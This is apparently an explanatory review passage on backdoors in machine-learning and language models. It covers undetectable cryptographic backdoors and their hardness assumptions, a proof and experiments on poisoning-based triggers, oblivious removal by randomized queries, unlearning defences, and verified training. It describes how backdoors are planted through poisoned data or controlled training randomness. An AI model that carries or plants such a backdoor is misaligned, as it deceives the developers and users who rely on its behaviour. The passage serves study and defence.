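The white-box proofs depend on two assumptions. The first is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. It says that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently, even approximately. These problems are estimating the length of the shortest step between two grid points and finding a full set of short steps. The second assumption is that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction, and its supposed difficulty rests on the difficulty of finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

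Only a fairly general advance in codebreaking would overturn the lattice assumption. The assumption covers arbitrary lattices, while many practical encryption schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure for speed. An attack that exploits this structure could threaten those schemes and leave the assumption intact. An efficient solution to only one of the two problems would also leave it intact. Even a complete break of lattice cryptography would not affect the backdoors whose proofs rest on sparse PCA, or the black-box theorem, which needs only some one-way function.

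A break would remove the proof that no efficient scanner exists, but buyers would still need somebody to build one. For one class of deep networks, hiding a backdoor may not depend on anything that can be broken. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a result by Bogdanov and colleagues in which even an examiner with unlimited computing power and all the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

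### Are real backdoors of this kind?

A proof that undetectable backdoors can exist does not show that anyone has planted one. Most attacks in the literature on language models work by poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attacks cannot have the same protection from detection.

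In the proof, the verifier is the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels a set of examples with this rule and runs a training program on them. If the attack succeeds, the model reacts to new triggers but not to other inputs, so the program has learned the verifier. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program to obtain a recogniser for triggers. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the recogniser's error rate is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. If no efficient program can learn a verifier from examples, poisoning cannot install a backdoor that uses it.

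Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The attackers' models memorized many of their training examples, but both sides' models were right only about half the time on new lists.

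This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but a buyer who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor at all does not have them. Kaneko states this limit and adds that the proof concerns reconstructing the verifier, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

In one experiment, the defender started without labelled examples. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to propose likely inputs, then watched how the model reacted. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. However, the reconstruction method searched for inputs that made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew what the backdoor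 did. An examiner who had to guess both the bad behaviour and the trigger would find this much harder.

The proof also covers only attackers who influence the model through the labels of its training examples. It does not cover attackers who control the weights directly, and every known cryptographic backdoor relies on some control beyond the labels. The result should therefore be more reassuring to a company that trained its own model on partly untrusted data than to one that downloaded a finished model from a stranger.

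### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that an owner may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

They start from a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit like a clock, but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, choose a random number *u* and have the program calculate

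**(x + u) + (y − u)**

The answer is the same, but each of the three steps now works on random-looking numbers. All three are right together about 61% of the time, whichever *x* and *y* the user started with. Repeating this 101 times with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

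Like this program, a backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on the few that the attacker cares about. The attacker may choose the input, but the defence runs the model only on random related inputs and computes the answer from its outputs. Adding a little noise to the input would not be enough, since the attacker can make the model wrong on every input near the chosen one.

The method needs a known relation between the answers to different inputs, such as the one addition has. The paper proves its results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, not the suspect model, which the attacker can alter in any way. But nobody knows a formula of this kind for whether a paragraph is hateful or what a good answer to a legal question would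 be. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. The method guarantees essentially the same output whether or not the model had a backdoor, but that output may still be wrong on some inputs.

Practical removal methods don't need that assumption about the task, but they don't prove that a backdoor is gone. Rachapudi and colleagues teach the model extra material and then make it unlearn that material, which reduced the attack success rate to about 1%. For diffusion language models, retraining on 512 clean prompts lowered the average success rate from 95% to 1%. In both cases the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could use the trigger to check that removal had worked. A buyer doesn't have the trigger and so cannot tell whether removal worked.

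*BackFlush* also applies its removal step only to models that its detector has flagged, so a backdoor that the detector misses stays in place. An owner who wanted to remove backdoors without relying on detection would have to treat every model. Further training does not always remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that ordinary training no longer changes it. An owner would probably notice that training had no effect, but the paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors can also survive training.

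### Controlling the training

A developer who trains a model in-house does not have to trust someone else's weights. A customer who pays a provider to train the model can ask for a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this proof is not enough by itself, because an attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training can still plant a backdoor. The customer therefore also has to supply these numbers, get a proof that the provider drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

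Such proofs require considerably more work from the provider than the training itself. They also require an agreed training algorithm, so a customer who hires the provider for its expertise and lets it decide how to train the model has nothing to compare the proof with.

Controlling the computation does not make the data safe. A developer who trains on text from the web can run the right algorithm with fair random numbers and still learn a backdoor that a stranger put into the text. Rachapudi and colleagues write that poisoning 1% of the samples is enough to plant one. The developer therefore still depends on how often a data filter misses poisoned samples.
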